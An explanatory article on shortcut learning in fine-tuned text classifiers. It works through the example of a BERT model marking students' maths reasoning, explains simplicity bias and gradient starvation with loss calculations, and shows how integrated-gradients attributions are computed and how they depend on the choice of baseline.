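# Shortcut learning in fine-tuned text classifiers and attribution methods for detecting it

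## What a classifier, a shortcut and an attribution are

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a language model, which means taking a model pretrained on a large amount of text and training it further on examples that people have labelled. Sometimes the classifier learns a rule that predicts the labels well for a reason nobody intended, but fails when the inputs change. Researchers call this shortcut learning. One way to detect it is to use attribution methods, which score each word of the input by how much it contributed to the classifier's output.

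A student is asked to work out (−8) − (−5). She subtracts the smaller size from the larger, 8 minus 5, and puts a minus sign in front because the numbers are negative. This gives −3, which is correct, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is +3. With two negative numbers, her rule works whenever the first is at least as far from zero as the second, so a teacher who set only questions of that sort would never catch the mistake.

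Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, use this example to introduce a study of real student responses from Eedi, a mathematics platform. In a companion paper, *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), they explain in examiners' terms that the student earns the answer mark but not the method mark. Her response is a flawed-reasoning case, meaning that the final answer is correct but the reasoning is wrong. A classifier meant to judge reasoning has to distinguish her response from that of a classmate who wrote −3 and understood why.

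### How text becomes a verdict

Such a classifier is usually built from BERT, a language model from Google. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, they ran the model over some 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, with 15 per cent of the tokens hidden at random. (A token is a word or a fragment of one, from a list of 30,000.) They adjusted the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it better at predicting the hidden tokens from the words on either side.

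The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version of BERT). This list starts as the sum of three others, one for the token itself, one for its position and one for which of two text segments it is in. Twelve layers then update the lists, and each layer adds information from all the other tokens to each token's list. Every input begins with a special classification token, whose list at the last layer, written *h* below, serves as a summary of the whole text.

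The second stage is fine-tuning. Here the developers add one small layer that turns the summary into a verdict. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives the step as an equation, which in two parts is

$$z = Wh + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The entries of *z* are the logits, one raw score per class, and they can be any size. The second formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the classes are "sound reasoning", "flawed reasoning" and "wrong answer", and the student's response produces logits of 3, 1 and −2. The probabilities are then 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, so the verdict is "sound reasoning".

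A human rater, though, labelled the response "flawed reasoning". Cross-entropy loss measures this mismatch as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class, here −ln 0.118, or about 2.13. With the label "sound reasoning", the loss would have been only 0.13. Training repeats this calculation over thousands of examples, each time shifting the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Devlin and colleagues shift all 110 million parameters, of which the new layer contributes only 2,304 weights for three classes, so fine-tuning can change what every layer of the model extracts from the text. The loss depends only on the probabilities and the label, so two rules that give the same probabilities on the training examples have the same loss, even if they use different parts of the text.

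These classifiers are old for the field but still widely used. Roitman (2026) puts their response time at 5 to 50 milliseconds and estimates that a large language model can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision as a specialised model.

The classifier receives one continuous sequence of tokens, so the developers have to join the parts of a response together, with separator tokens at the joins. The student's response might go in like this:

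| Part of the input | Text | Name of the span |
|---|---|---|
| Question | (−8) − (−5) = ? | |
| Student's answer | −3 | answer span |
| Student's explanation | 8 minus 5 is 3, and since there are negatives, the answer is −3 | explanation span |

The answer span is the set of tokens that state the final answer, and the explanation span is the set that give the reasoning for it. Researchers separate the two to find out how much of a verdict came from each. The boundary is sometimes unclear. This student repeats her answer at the end of her explanation, so the researcher has to decide which span the second −3 belongs to.

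### What makes a rule a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. The paper reaches this definition by narrowing down the set of all possible rules, which can be illustrated with a classifier that judges whether the reasoning in students' work is sound. Most possible rules are useless, such as marking a response as sound whenever it contains the digit 8. A rule that memorises every training response is perfect in training but fails on new responses, which is overfitting. A shortcut, such as "if the answer is correct, the reasoning is sound", works well on new responses as long as they resemble the old ones. The intended rule checks the reasoning and keeps working when the mix of responses changes.

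The student's own rule for negative numbers has the same character. It was good enough for the question in front of her.

Some film reviews state a rating, a short summary that usually agrees with the rest of the text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which BERT classifiers trained to separate positive from negative reviews learned to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contained a phrase like "3 out of 10". In a blog post of the same title, Filippova and Ebert (2022) add that "7 out of 10" is enough for a positive classification even when the rest of the review has been rewritten to be negative.

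A classifier may also make errors unrelated to a shortcut, for example when the spelling is garbled or the explanation is too short to judge (the Eedi explanations average 16 words). These errors can occur on any response, whereas a shortcut's errors are concentrated where the shortcut and the intended rule disagree. For the marking classifier, those are the responses with flawed reasoning. One wrong verdict on the student with −3 is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, since the classifier could also have misread her explanation.

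It is harder to separate a shortcut from a useful cue. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes spurious correlations as features that are useful in the training data but unreliable in general, and notes that people often use the term without a formal definition. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, supply a formal definition based on two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature in an example that has it would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, and a good classifier should disregard it. The word "not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, and a classifier that disregarded it would perform worse.

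The answer span is the same kind of feature as "not". A correct answer is necessary for the label "sound reasoning", because if the student had written +3 instead of −3, the right label would be "wrong answer", whatever her explanation. Any competent marker, human or machine, therefore has to use the answer. But a correct answer isn't sufficient, as her case shows. Joshi and colleagues argue that relying on a necessary feature is a problem only when the model ignores the other features that the label also depends on. The marking classifier should therefore rely on the answer span to some extent, and it goes wrong when it neglects the explanation span. This makes shortcuts harder to detect, because showing that a classifier uses the answer tokens isn't enough to show that it has learned a shortcut.

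A model does not necessarily use a cue that is present in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and a later relative, RoBERTa, on the same data for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. In that data, certain patterns of negation and absolute words are associated with the label "contradiction". For three of these patterns, editing out the wording lowered BERT's probability for "contradiction" in all three training runs, while the effect on RoBERTa was too small to distinguish from zero.

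### Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

Developers judge a classifier on a held-out test set, a random portion of the labelled data kept out of training. This catches overfitting, because memorised responses don't help with new ones, but it doesn't catch shortcuts, because a random split puts the same regularities in both the training and test sets. Geirhos and colleagues show the problem with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners and smaller. Rules based on shape, size or position would all pass a test on similar images. When the researchers moved the objects, the network's performance fell to the level of guessing, which showed that it had learned to use position.

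The same thing happens with text. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained a classifier on a well-known inference dataset and got 89.4 per cent accuracy, then trained the same architecture on only the second sentence of each pair. Without the first sentence there is no relation to judge, and guessing would give 33.3 per cent, but this second classifier scored 61.6 per cent. Something in the wording of the second sentences predicts the label in both the training and test sets. We can't tell from the first classifier's score whether it relies on this wording too.

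Accuracy can also hide a shortcut when the cases that would reveal it are rare. The test set in Imran and Bulathwela's companion paper holds 3,702 responses: 2,221 correct answers with sound reasoning, 61 correct answers with flawed reasoning and, by subtraction, 1,420 wrong answers. A rule based on the answer key alone would classify 3,641 of them correctly, an accuracy of 98.4 per cent, but would miss every flawed-reasoning case. Recall, the share of the true members of a class that a classifier finds, reveals this failure because the rule's recall on flawed reasoning is zero. (The fine-tuned BERT in that study found a little over half of the 61.) Recall is informative here only because the raters labelled those cases separately. If they had recorded only whether the final answer was correct, the rule would have scored perfectly.

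The usual remedy is a test set in which the cue no longer predicts the label. In HANS, a test set for natural language inference, the sentences in each pair share their words whether or not the second follows from the first. For example, "The actor paid the doctor" uses only words from "The actor was paid by the doctor" but does not follow from it. Joshi and colleagues report that a fine-tuned BERT was right on 99.2 per cent of the pairs where the second sentence follows and 12.9 per cent of those where it does not, as one would expect if the model treated shared words as proof. They also report that the same model was right on 82.5 per cent of the non-following cases among high-overlap pairs from the ordinary evaluation data. It is difficult to break a cue without changing anything else. HANS also relies on grammar that is rare in the training data, such as passive constructions, so some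 of the drop in accuracy comes from unfamiliar sentences and not from the shortcut.

### Attributions, faithful and plausible

The architecture doesn't directly show which words mattered, because every layer mixes information from all the tokens. An attribution gives each token a score that estimates its contribution to the output. A researcher can then compare the total score for the answer span with the total for the explanation span. Integrated gradients, for instance, computes the scores by adding up the output's sensitivity to each token along a path from a blank reference input to the real one.

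Different attribution methods can give the same token very different scores. Bastings and colleagues applied four common methods to the same BERT prediction on a sentence from a film review that contained the name "eastwood". One method gave that token the highest score in the sentence, another gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients placed it somewhere in between. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

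Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Suppose an attribution for the student's response puts most of the weight on "since there are negatives". It is plausible, because a mathematics teacher would underline the same words, but the classifier may still have relied on the −3. A researcher who already suspects an answer shortcut can just as easily be convinced by an attribution that highlights the −3, even if the classifier relied on something else.

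Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the correct outputs, but they would learn nothing true about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation simplifies, and prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

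Researchers cannot establish that an attribution is faithful just by looking at it, so they use several kinds of evidence. In theoretical work, they use the loss and the composition of the data to derive which rules training should favour. They also plant shortcuts in training data so that they know in advance which tokens a faithful attribution should pick out. In observational studies, they record the outputs and attributions of a classifier trained on ordinary data. To test a dependence directly, they remove or rewrite part of the input, for example by giving the student's −3 a sound explanation, and check whether the output changes. They can also change the data or the loss so that the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label, retrain the classifier, and measure whether the characteristic errors disappear.

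## Why training on labelled answers favours the answer tokens

### How much of the loss the answer removes

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to lower the loss, so one way to estimate how strongly it favours a shortcut is to calculate how much loss the shortcut removes by itself. The test set of Imran and Bulathwela contains 2,221 correct answers with sound reasoning, 1,420 wrong answers and 61 flawed-reasoning cases. We assume that the training data has the same mix, and we merge the last two groups so that the classifier only has to decide whether a response shows a misconception. The correct label is then "misconception" for 1,481 of the 3,702 responses, or 40 per cent.

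A classifier that has learned nothing about the text can do no better than give every response a 40 per cent probability of a misconception. Its average cross-entropy, in nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), is

$$-0.40\ln 0.40 - 0.60\ln 0.60 \approx 0.673$$

Now suppose that it learns to tell whether the answer is correct, and nothing else. Every wrong answer has the label "misconception", so the loss on those responses drops to zero. Of the 2,282 correct answers, 61 have flawed reasoning, so the best probability it can give them all is 61/2,282, or 2.67 per cent. The average over the whole set becomes

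$$\frac{2282}{3702}\left(-0.0267\ln 0.0267 - 0.9733\ln 0.9733\right) \approx 0.076$$

Using the answer alone removes 89 per cent of the loss. Judging every explanation perfectly as well would remove only the other 11 per cent. With three separate classes, using the answer alone cuts the loss by 90 per cent, from 0.742 to 0.076. The classifier has in effect learned the answer-key rule described earlier, which has 98.4 per cent accuracy and zero recall on flawed reasoning.

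| Group | Responses | Loss on each, knowing nothing | Loss on each, knowing the answer's correctness | Total loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, sound reasoning | 2,221 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 60 |
| Wrong answer | 1,420 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer, flawed reasoning | 61 | 0.92 | 3.62 | 221 |

Learning the answer rule leaves little loss overall, but it roughly quadruples the loss on each of the 61 flawed-reasoning cases, because the classifier is now confident of the wrong label. Those cases account for 79 per cent of the remaining loss, so there is still some pressure to improve. Each response pushes the score for "misconception" up or down by the gap between its label and the predicted probability. The 61 flawed cases push it up by 0.973 each and the 2,221 sound ones push it down by 0.027 each, for a total of 59.4 in each direction. The pushes cancel for any feature that all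 the correct answers share, so only a feature that distinguishes the 61 from the rest can lower the loss further.

A classifier could fit the examples its shortcut gets wrong by learning to use the explanations or by memorising those particular responses. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes a linear model that used a shortcut for most training examples and overfitted the rest, although a perfectly reliable feature was available. Its training loss fell to around one billionth, so a very low training loss is not evidence that a classifier uses the explanations.

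The calculation uses the ordinary loss, but Imran and Bulathwela trained their BERT with a weighted loss, in which errors on some classes count for more. If the weights made the three classes count equally, knowing the answer would reduce the loss by 58 per cent, from 1.10 to 0.46, leaving far more loss that the explanations could reduce. Weighting changes how much each feature can reduce the loss, but not how hard the feature is to learn.

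### Simplicity bias

Checking the answer is much easier than judging the reasoning. The Eedi responses cover only 15 multiple-choice questions, so a classifier can learn the answer key as a list of 15 correct options. To judge the reasoning, it has to interpret free text that students phrase in many ways.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to settle on simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as that feature allows. In their toy model, each input is a list of *d* numbers. The first number is −1 for one class and 1 for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. The second is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other, which takes two thresholds. Either number alone is enough for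 perfect accuracy, and the rest are noise.

They then proved what gradient descent does to a network with one hidden layer of *k* units. Writing $w_{1j}$ and $w_{2j}$ for the weights from the first and second numbers to hidden unit *j*, training ends, with high probability, near

$$|w_{1j}| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_{2j}| = O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right)$$

where *O* means "at most a constant multiple of". The weight on the simple number exceeds the other by a factor that grows with the square root of *d*, and the weight on the harder number hardly moves from its random starting value.

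Shah and colleagues shuffled one feature at a time across the test examples to see whether a trained network depended on it. They trained one network on data with one simple feature and 249 harder ones, all of which predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the 249 harder ones made no difference. They got the same result with pictures that joined a handwritten digit (0 or 1) to a photograph (a car or a truck). Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4 per cent accuracy.

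In the experiment closest to the marking problem, Shah and colleagues used a simple feature that was right 95 per cent of the time and harder features that were right 100 per cent of the time. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95 per cent on new data. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the harder ones and scored 100 per cent. In the student data, the answer's correctness is also a simple, slightly imperfect feature, at 98.4 per cent.

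### Gradient starvation

Simplicity explains why the answer might come first, but a network could in principle go on to learn the explanation afterwards. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, gave a reason why it often doesn't, and named it gradient starvation. Suppose that every example of a class contains feature 1, that a fraction λ of them also contains feature 2, and that neither occurs in the other class. Let *a* and *b* be the network's sensitivity to the two features and *v* > 0 the weight on its output. During training the sensitivities grow at the rates

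$$a' = \frac{\lambda v}{1+e^{v(a+b)}} + \frac{(1-\lambda)v}{1+e^{va}}, \qquad b' = \frac{\lambda v}{1+e^{v(a+b)}}$$

The factor 1/(1 + e^…) is the probability that the network still gives to the wrong class. As *a* grows, this factor shrinks in both equations, so the network stops learning feature 2 once feature 1 has made the examples that contain it easy to classify. With λ = 0.1, if training stops when the network is 99.99 per cent confident in its classification, its confidence on an example with only feature 2 is at most 72 per cent, even though feature 2 never occurs in the other class. To test this, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened every dog photograph and darkened every cat photograph in a training set. The resulting network classified similarly altered pictures perfectly but scored 43.2 per cent on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing.

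Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this into a general definition. They split what a network can learn into independent features, each with a strength *s*, and write *r* for the trained network's response to a feature. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

$$\frac{d r_j}{d (s_i^2)} < 0$$

Making one of two features stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. This has been proved for cross-entropy loss when the two features differ in strength and some examples contain both. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its parameters barely move during training. The second assumption does not hold for a fine-tuned BERT.

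Their experiments go beyond those assumptions. One task was to tell blond hair from dark in a set of 162,000 celebrity photographs, with blond men making up 0.85 per cent of the training data. A standard network classified 94.6 per cent of the test photographs correctly on average, but only 40.4 per cent in its worst group. Adding a penalty on large logits, which according to the theory stops one feature from suppressing the learning of another, raised accuracy in the worst group to 83.2 per cent and lowered the average to 91.6 per cent. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since they set four extra parameters for this task, but reducing the failure by interfering with the supposed mechanism is better evidence for that mechanism than the failure alone.

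Pezeshki and colleagues also borrow a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network trained on the book can reach zero loss by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. They accept that the network will learn to follow the arrows, but object if it doesn't learn chess too. Likewise, a marking classifier can use the answer span as long as it also learns the other features relevant to the mark.

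### What later work has confirmed and qualified

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) defined the bias more generally and established it for networks with one hidden layer. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated how well a feature predicts the label from how easily the network can extract it, which they call availability. Pezeshki and colleagues' "strength" combines the two. Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the statistically best classifier, so that sensible use of a feature didn't count as bias. When a core feature was right 90 per cent of the time and a far more available shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time, networks relied too heavily on the shortcut, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed little of this bias.

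Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, nevertheless found shortcuts in linear networks, but these were features that most of the training examples shared. In their analysis, the error along feature *i* shrinks with training time *t* as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where η is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is larger for features that more of the examples share. The network learns such features sooner and, as long as the examples within a group vary, they still have more influence after training. This fits the student data, where 3,641 responses agree with the answer rule and 61 do not.

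Researchers agree less about the cause. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* attributes shortcuts to cross-entropy training, which tends to maximise the margin between classes, but Lim and colleagues show that shortcuts can persist when a penalty controls the margin. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) cites evidence that methods which don't use gradients also favour simple solutions, perhaps because far more parameter settings produce simple rules than complex ones. If so, gradient starvation can't be the only cause. *Position* (2026), a review of research on training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks favour patterns because they are frequent, and that in most data these patterns also happen to be simple. All these accounts predict that training will favour the answer tokens, since the answer rule is simple, frequent and predictive, but they would differ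 on which remedy should work.

The most useful qualification concerns the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were choosing the rule *p* with the lowest total cost

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where *L* is the cost of describing the rule, *N* the number of training examples and *D* the rule's excess loss per example. A complex rule wins only when there are enough examples to repay its higher description cost. Suppose that judging explanations costs 1,000 nats more to describe than the answer key. It saves at most 0.076 nats per response, so it would pay for itself after about 13,000 responses. A rule of the same cost that saved as much as the answer key does, 0.597 nats, would need about 1,700.

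The figure of 1,000 is invented, but Marty and colleagues tested the theory's predictions. They trained image networks on digits whose colours also predicted the label, and on a variant with a complex cue, and recorded the dataset size at which each network switched from one feature to the other. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. These networks started from random parameters, and Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn. If so, a BERT that already represents much of what sentences mean might need far fewer examples.

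The extreme form of the bias is not inevitable either. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the joined digits and photographs again and reports that a method based on the networks' top-ranked components gets them to use the photograph. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that, in language models, features of sentence form dominate the gradient and slow the learning of meaning. It assumes that the loss curves much more steeply along the directions for form, and supports this assumption with measurements.

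### Which of two text features a classifier follows

Most of this evidence comes from images, artificial numbers and small networks. In 2026, researchers tested which text features a pretrained language model, Qwen3-1.7B, relies on when it is fine-tuned on labels that two features predict equally well. They used 37 features with two values each, such as language (Spanish or English) and content (code or prose). In one training set, the first class was Spanish code and the second was English prose, so either feature alone predicted the labels perfectly. The fine-tuned classifier was then tested on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features indicate different classes, and it classified the passages by language.

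They ran 1,326 such contests, covering 663 pairs of features with each pair combined both ways round. For each contest they measured the classifier's preference for feature A over feature B in log-odds, averaged over the two kinds of test passage, and found that one number per feature predicted it well:

$$\text{preference for A over B} \approx s_A - s_B$$

The strengths work like chess ratings. When they were fitted to every pair of features but one, the higher-rated feature won the remaining contest 92.4 per cent of the time. The same test gave 96.5 per cent for linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations while the model stays unchanged. The fine-tuning and probe rankings agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.63. A probe mostly followed whichever feature shifted the average activations more, whereas fine-tuning gave extra strength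 to short fixed strings. A probe on the original model is therefore a poor predictor of which features fine-tuning will favour.

The language of a passage was among the strongest features, and whether the passage made false claims was among the weakest. Nobody tested "correct final answer" against "sound reasoning", but fine-tuning would probably favour the answer, because judging reasoning is surely closer to spotting false claims than to recognising Spanish, and a final answer is the kind of short string that fine-tuning favoured.

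When the researchers added counterexamples labelled by the weaker feature, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the data. The loss calculation depends on shares, so it may understate the effect of a few dozen or a few hundred flawed-reasoning cases in the student data. Adding one whole kind of conflicting passage to the training data gave the intended behaviour on the other kind in 69 per cent of cases, but failed where the gap in strength was large. AI agents wrote most of the code for these experiments without a detailed human review, and the experiments' designer estimated about an 80 per cent chance that the overall account is right. The exact figures deserve less weight than the ranking, much of which reappeared in other models.

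### Whether modelling the whole text protects against shortcuts

The classifiers discussed so far are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier learns the probability of the text given each label and picks the label under which the text is most likely. Because it has to model every token, it might be less able to neglect an explanation. Earlier experiments, mostly on images, suggested that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts.

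Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found the opposite for text. They first trained small networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) on artificial data in which a spurious feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time. The discriminative network had higher accuracy on its worst group than the generative one, and more data did not close the gap. They then had a language model rewrite film reviews so that, in training, 90 per cent of positive reviews were in Gen Z slang and 90 per cent of negative ones in mock Shakespeare, while test reviews had random styles. Accuracy in the worst group was about 27 per cent for BERT and near zero for a generative classifier built on GPT-2.

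The experiments also used real online comments labelled for toxicity, in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or women act as the shortcut. The "pseudo-generative" models in the table learn to model the text and its label together, but classify by predicting the label directly.

| Pretrained model | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 93.0% | 44.8% |
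| GPT-2, generative | 88.3% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, pseudo-generative | 92.5% | 40.6% |
| Masked language model, pseudo-generative | 92.5% | 50.0% |

Kasa and colleagues explain that a generative model learns a shortcut as part of what texts in a class look like, so a text that breaks the pattern seems unlikely under its true label. Only the small networks isolate this cause, because BERT and GPT-2 also differ in many other ways. Each text model was also trained with only one random seed, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise. But the results show that having to model every word is not enough to protect a model from shortcuts. A model can assign probabilities to every word of an explanation and still base its verdict on the answer.

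### From a tendency to a particular model

These are tendencies, and individual models sometimes depart from them. In the contests on Qwen3-1.7B, when two features were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the classifier followed.

Imran and Bulathwela's BERT classifier found 35 of the 61 flawed-reasoning cases, so it must have used the explanations at least some of the time. The loss calculation doesn't show whether it missed the other 26 because it made too little use of the explanations or because it misinterpreted them. Determining that requires measurements on the trained model for each response.

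## Integrated gradients and how to compare two spans of text

### Why the plain gradient misleads

One way to measure how much a trained classifier relies on a token is to change the token's embedding slightly and see how much the output changes. The gradient with respect to the input gives the rate at which BERT's output changes with each of the 768 numbers in the embedding. (Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters.) A large gradient at the "−3" in the student's response suggests that the verdict depends on her answer.

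The gradient misleads when the output is saturated, meaning that it has levelled off and no longer responds to small changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a function of one number:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1-x)$$

If a model's output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays at 1, its gradient at *x* = 2 is zero. An attribution based on the gradient at that point therefore gives *x* no credit, even though the output would be 0 if *x* were 0.

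The gradient also shrinks when a classifier is confident. With two classes, the gradient of a probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of the logit behind it. This factor is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.001 when it is 99.9 per cent sure. It shrinks every token's gradient in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect comparisons between tokens. Saturation inside the network is a bigger problem, because the signal from a correct answer may have levelled off while the signal from the explanation has not. The gradient would then be larger for the explanation even if the answer had determined the verdict.

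### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients (IG) to solve this problem. The method starts from a baseline *x′*, an input that stands for absent information, and moves in a straight line to the real input *x*. The attribution to coordinate *i*, which for BERT is one of the 768 numbers of one token, is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

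Here *F* is the output and α is the fraction of the path covered so far. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the distance the coordinate moves. In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so *x* gets an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

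Real networks behave much like this. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of an image classifier as a picture fades in from a baseline. The output for the correct class rises early and then flattens, so most of the attribution comes from the early part of the path.

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a large network, so researchers take *m* evenly spaced points and average the gradients there:

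$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the one-number example, five steps give 0.8 instead of 1, and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the right value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

### The axioms

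Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a faulty attribution method from a classifier that behaves oddly, so they listed properties, or axioms, that any good method should have.

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

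This makes each attribution a share of the change in the output. It also provides a check on the arithmetic, since if the attributions sum to 0.8 when the output changed by 1, *m* is too small. The equation requires the gradient to exist almost everywhere along the path. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives the counterexample max(*x*₁, *x*₂) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the gradient is undefined at every point because *x*₁ = *x*₂.

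Sensitivity requires a nonzero attribution for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The plain gradient violates this in the saturation example. A companion axiom requires zero attribution for any feature that the function does not depend on.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks receive identical attributions if they give the same output on every input, even if their layers are arranged differently. Gradients have this property, but the earlier methods DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not, because they replace gradients with finite differences between layers.

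The original paper also claimed that only methods that add up gradients along some path could satisfy such axioms together with linearity (the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the claim is false as stated. It relies on a cost-sharing theorem from economics, which assumes that costs never fall as demand rises, but a network's output can fall as an input increases. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom that a function that never decreases must not have negative attributions. They also pointed out that completeness implies sensitivity for IG but not for attribution methods in general. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) has since identified other sets of axioms that single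 out IG. This work establishes that IG is a well-defined way of dividing up a difference in output. Whether that division is informative about shortcuts depends on the baseline and on how the model combines its inputs.

### An example by hand

Suppose that a classifier's score for "sound reasoning" is

$$f(a,e) = 2a + e + ae$$

where *a* is 1 if the response has its answer and 0 if the answer is blank, and *e* does the same for the explanation. The gradient is 2 + *e* with respect to *a*, and 1 + *a* with respect to *e*. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both variables equal α, so

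$$\mathrm{IG}_a = \int_0^1 (2+\alpha)\,d\alpha = 2.5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_e = \int_0^1 (1+\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1.5$$

The two add up to 4, which is *f*(1, 1) − *f*(0, 0), as completeness requires. The plain gradient at (1, 1) is 3 for the answer and 2 for the explanation, which add up to 5 because the gradient counts the product *ae* once for each variable.

If the baseline is instead (1, 0), a response with its answer but no explanation, the answer doesn't change along the path. The factor in front of its integral is therefore zero, so the answer gets an attribution of 0 and the explanation gets 2.

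| Baseline | Output at the baseline | IG for the answer | IG for the explanation | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | How do the two share the gain over a blank response? |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | What does the explanation add once the answer is there? |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 0 | What does the answer add once the explanation is there? |

All three rows are correct for the same model and input, so choosing a baseline means choosing a question. The second row is arguably the most relevant for flawed-reasoning cases, since every such response has a correct answer and a marker wants to know how the explanation affects the verdict. But the answer's zero attribution in that row is not evidence that the classifier ignores the answer. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* makes the same point with a medical model and a baseline of zeros. A patient whose blood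 sugar was zero would get zero attribution for blood sugar, even though that level would be fatal.

The product *ae* is an interaction, an effect that neither part has without the other. *Distributing Synergy Functions* proves that IG, from a baseline of zero, divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. The answer and the explanation therefore get half of *ae* each, which raises the coefficients 2 and 1 to attributions of 2.5 and 1.5. If the term were *ae*³, which has the same value at (1, 1), the answer would get a quarter and the explanation three quarters. The Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added, gives half to each in both cases.

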